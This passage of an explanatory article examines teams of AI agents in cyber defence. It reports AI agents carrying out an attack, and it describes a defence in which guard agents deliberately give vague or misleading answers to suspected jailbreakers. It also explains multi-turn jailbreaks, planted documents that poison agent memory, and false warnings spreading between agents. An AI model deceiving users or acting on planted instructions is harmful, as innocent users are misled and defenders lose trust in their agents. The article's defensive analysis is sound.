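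The test for success is also lenient, since a repair counts if it stops one attack step, even if the attacker still steals the data. Combining the full team's successful repairs cut the share of attack steps that worked by about 52 percentage points, with little improvement after the fourth repair. A repair could also pass the connection checks and still break the payroll system. Frydman and colleagues leave it to people to review repairs before using them on a real network.

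### Guarding a model over a long conversation

Cooperating agents can also protect a language model from people trying to get harmful answers from it. A filter that judges each message separately may refuse one attempt after another without detecting that the same person keeps rewording the request. *Stateful Cooperative Agents Safeguarding LLMs Against Evolving Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses four agents that keep a record of the whole conversation. One delays suspicious users with slow or vague replies, another gives harmless but misleading answers, a third studies the record for patterns, and a fourth decides what to do.

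The first agent adds up the evidence from every turn, giving less weight to older ones. If e<sub>t</sub> is the evidence of an attack in turn t, and λ is a number between 0 and 1, the total is

e<sub>t</sub> + λe<sub>t−1</sub> + λ²e<sub>t−2</sub> + …

which the agent converts into a score between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, three equally suspicious messages in a row produce a total 1.75 times as high as one alone. Persistence therefore counts against an attacker, but one odd question early in a conversation soon matters very little.

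Li and colleagues tested the system with 5,200 hostile prompts, using GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 as the protected models. Attacks over several turns succeeded 3.2 per cent of the time on average. They report that this is 69 per cent lower than the average for five other defences, but it is only roughly a quarter lower than the rate for the best of them, GoalPriority, which let through about 4.3 per cent. With Gemini 2.5 Pro the two were almost level, at 2.6 and 2.8 per cent.

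Teamwork may not explain all of this improvement. The four guarding agents all ran on GPT-5, even when protecting another model, so DeepSeek-V3 had help from a second model as well as from teamwork. A fairer comparison would be between the team and a single GPT-5 guard with the same record of the conversation.

The agents misled attackers in about a third of conversations. Misleading attackers wastes their time and may hide which requests the system has recognised as attacks. But the same tactic could harm an innocent user whom the system mistakes for an attacker, because they may rely on a plausible but useless answer when a refusal would have led them to look elsewhere.

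### Reconstructing an attack

Agents can also help defenders work out what an attacker did. Hugging Face's analysis of the July attack covered about 17,600 automated actions. A person who spent one minute on each would need 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks. OpenAI's investigators had roughly 1,300 transcripts to read. If these averaged a million tokens each, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours. AI agents did most of the reading, and the investigators published their report the month after the attack.

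Saving time on reading helps only if the conclusions are right. The model that read the transcripts missed data and invented differences, and a similar mistake during an attack could lead defenders to cancel the wrong password or overlook a compromised machine. It would be sensible for agents to find the relevant entries and for people or simple programs to check them against the original logs before anyone acts.

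The records may also contain text written by the attacker. Chu warns that a document planted for an agent to find can corrupt its memory and influence its work weeks later. An agent that reads logs should therefore treat them only as evidence and not be able to change the network directly.

### When defenders mislead one another

A team of defending agents can spread a false message faster than any single agent could, because agents may trust one another, as in Chu's example of the help-desk and billing agents. MINJA, a study Chu cites, tested the first step of such an attack and planted false records in an agent's memory 98.2 per cent of the time. If several defenders share a memory, one false record could reach them all.

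How far a mistake spreads depends partly on how the team is organised. A central coordinator can stop a false report before it reaches every agent. Coordinators like this limited the spread of errors in the experiments by Kim and colleagues. But if an attacker deceives the coordinator, the whole team may act on false information.

Checking messages can make a large difference. Suppose each agent that believes a false warning passes it to four others, and each of them has a 50 per cent chance of believing it. Every believer then creates two more on average, so the number of new believers doubles with each round until the warning has reached most of the team. If checking cuts the chance to 20 per cent, each believer creates only 0.8 new ones. In a large team, the warning would then reach

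1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5

believers on average, including the first, before it died out.

The most damaging result may be a joint decision to shut down a healthy service. Suppose five defenders vote on whether to switch off a payment system, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking that an attacker controls it. If they judge independently, a majority will be wrong only about 0.9 per cent of the time. If an attacker controls one of the five votes, the risk rises to about 5 per cent. If all five rely on the same report, and it has a 10 per cent chance of being false, the risk is the same as for a single defender, although the agreement among them makes the decision look more reliable.

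Copies of one model may also misread the same evidence in the same way, so a team should give its members different evidence or have a different model check the most serious decisions. A deceived defender can still sign a false warning, so defenders should send the evidence behind a warning as well as sign it. They should also start with steps that are easy to undo, such as a traffic block that expires after ten minutes.

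### Which side gains more from teamwork?

An attacker needs to succeed only once to get into a network, so a defender has to stop every attempt. If a network has 100 possible routes in and each has a 1 per cent chance of being open, the chance that at least one is open is 63 per cent. A group of agents can try all the routes at once and share what it finds.

But most attacks have several stages, and defenders may need to notice only one. If they have an even chance of noticing each of three stages, they will miss all three only 12.5 per cent of the time. They still have to act quickly enough, which OpenAI did not do after noticing its agents in June.

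Attackers can also tolerate more mistakes and failures than defenders. An attacking agent that tries the wrong password usually loses only time, while a defending agent that isolates the wrong machine stops other people's work. The Hugging Face attack continued after all eleven main coordinators had stopped, but a defending agent that fails may leave part of the network unguarded.

How sure a defender should be before isolating a machine depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the chance that an attacker controls the machine, L the loss from leaving it connected if so, and C the cost of isolating it if not. Isolating it is worthwhile if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, or

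p > C ÷ (C + L)

If leaving a compromised laptop connected would do nine times as much harm as isolating a clean one, defenders should isolate a laptop once the probability that it is compromised exceeds 10 per cent. For a hospital server where the two mistakes are equally harmful, they should wait until the probability exceeds 50 per cent. If a team used the 10 per cent threshold for both, an attacker could plant just enough evidence to make the team isolate the server.

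Defenders have advantages that may make up for this. They have lawful access to the whole network, so they can collect logs from every machine, change passwords and set up decoys. They can give their agents secure channels and clear roles before an attack begins, whereas the Hugging Face agents had to invent mailboxes and signatures as they went along. Defenders can also rehearse on a copy of the network, although keeping the copy accurate takes money and staff that a small organisation may not have.

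A fair comparison would give both sides the same model and budget, let both adapt, and count the outages that defenders cause as well as the break-ins they prevent. It should also include a single defending agent with the team's full budget, to separate the effect of teamwork from that of extra computing power.
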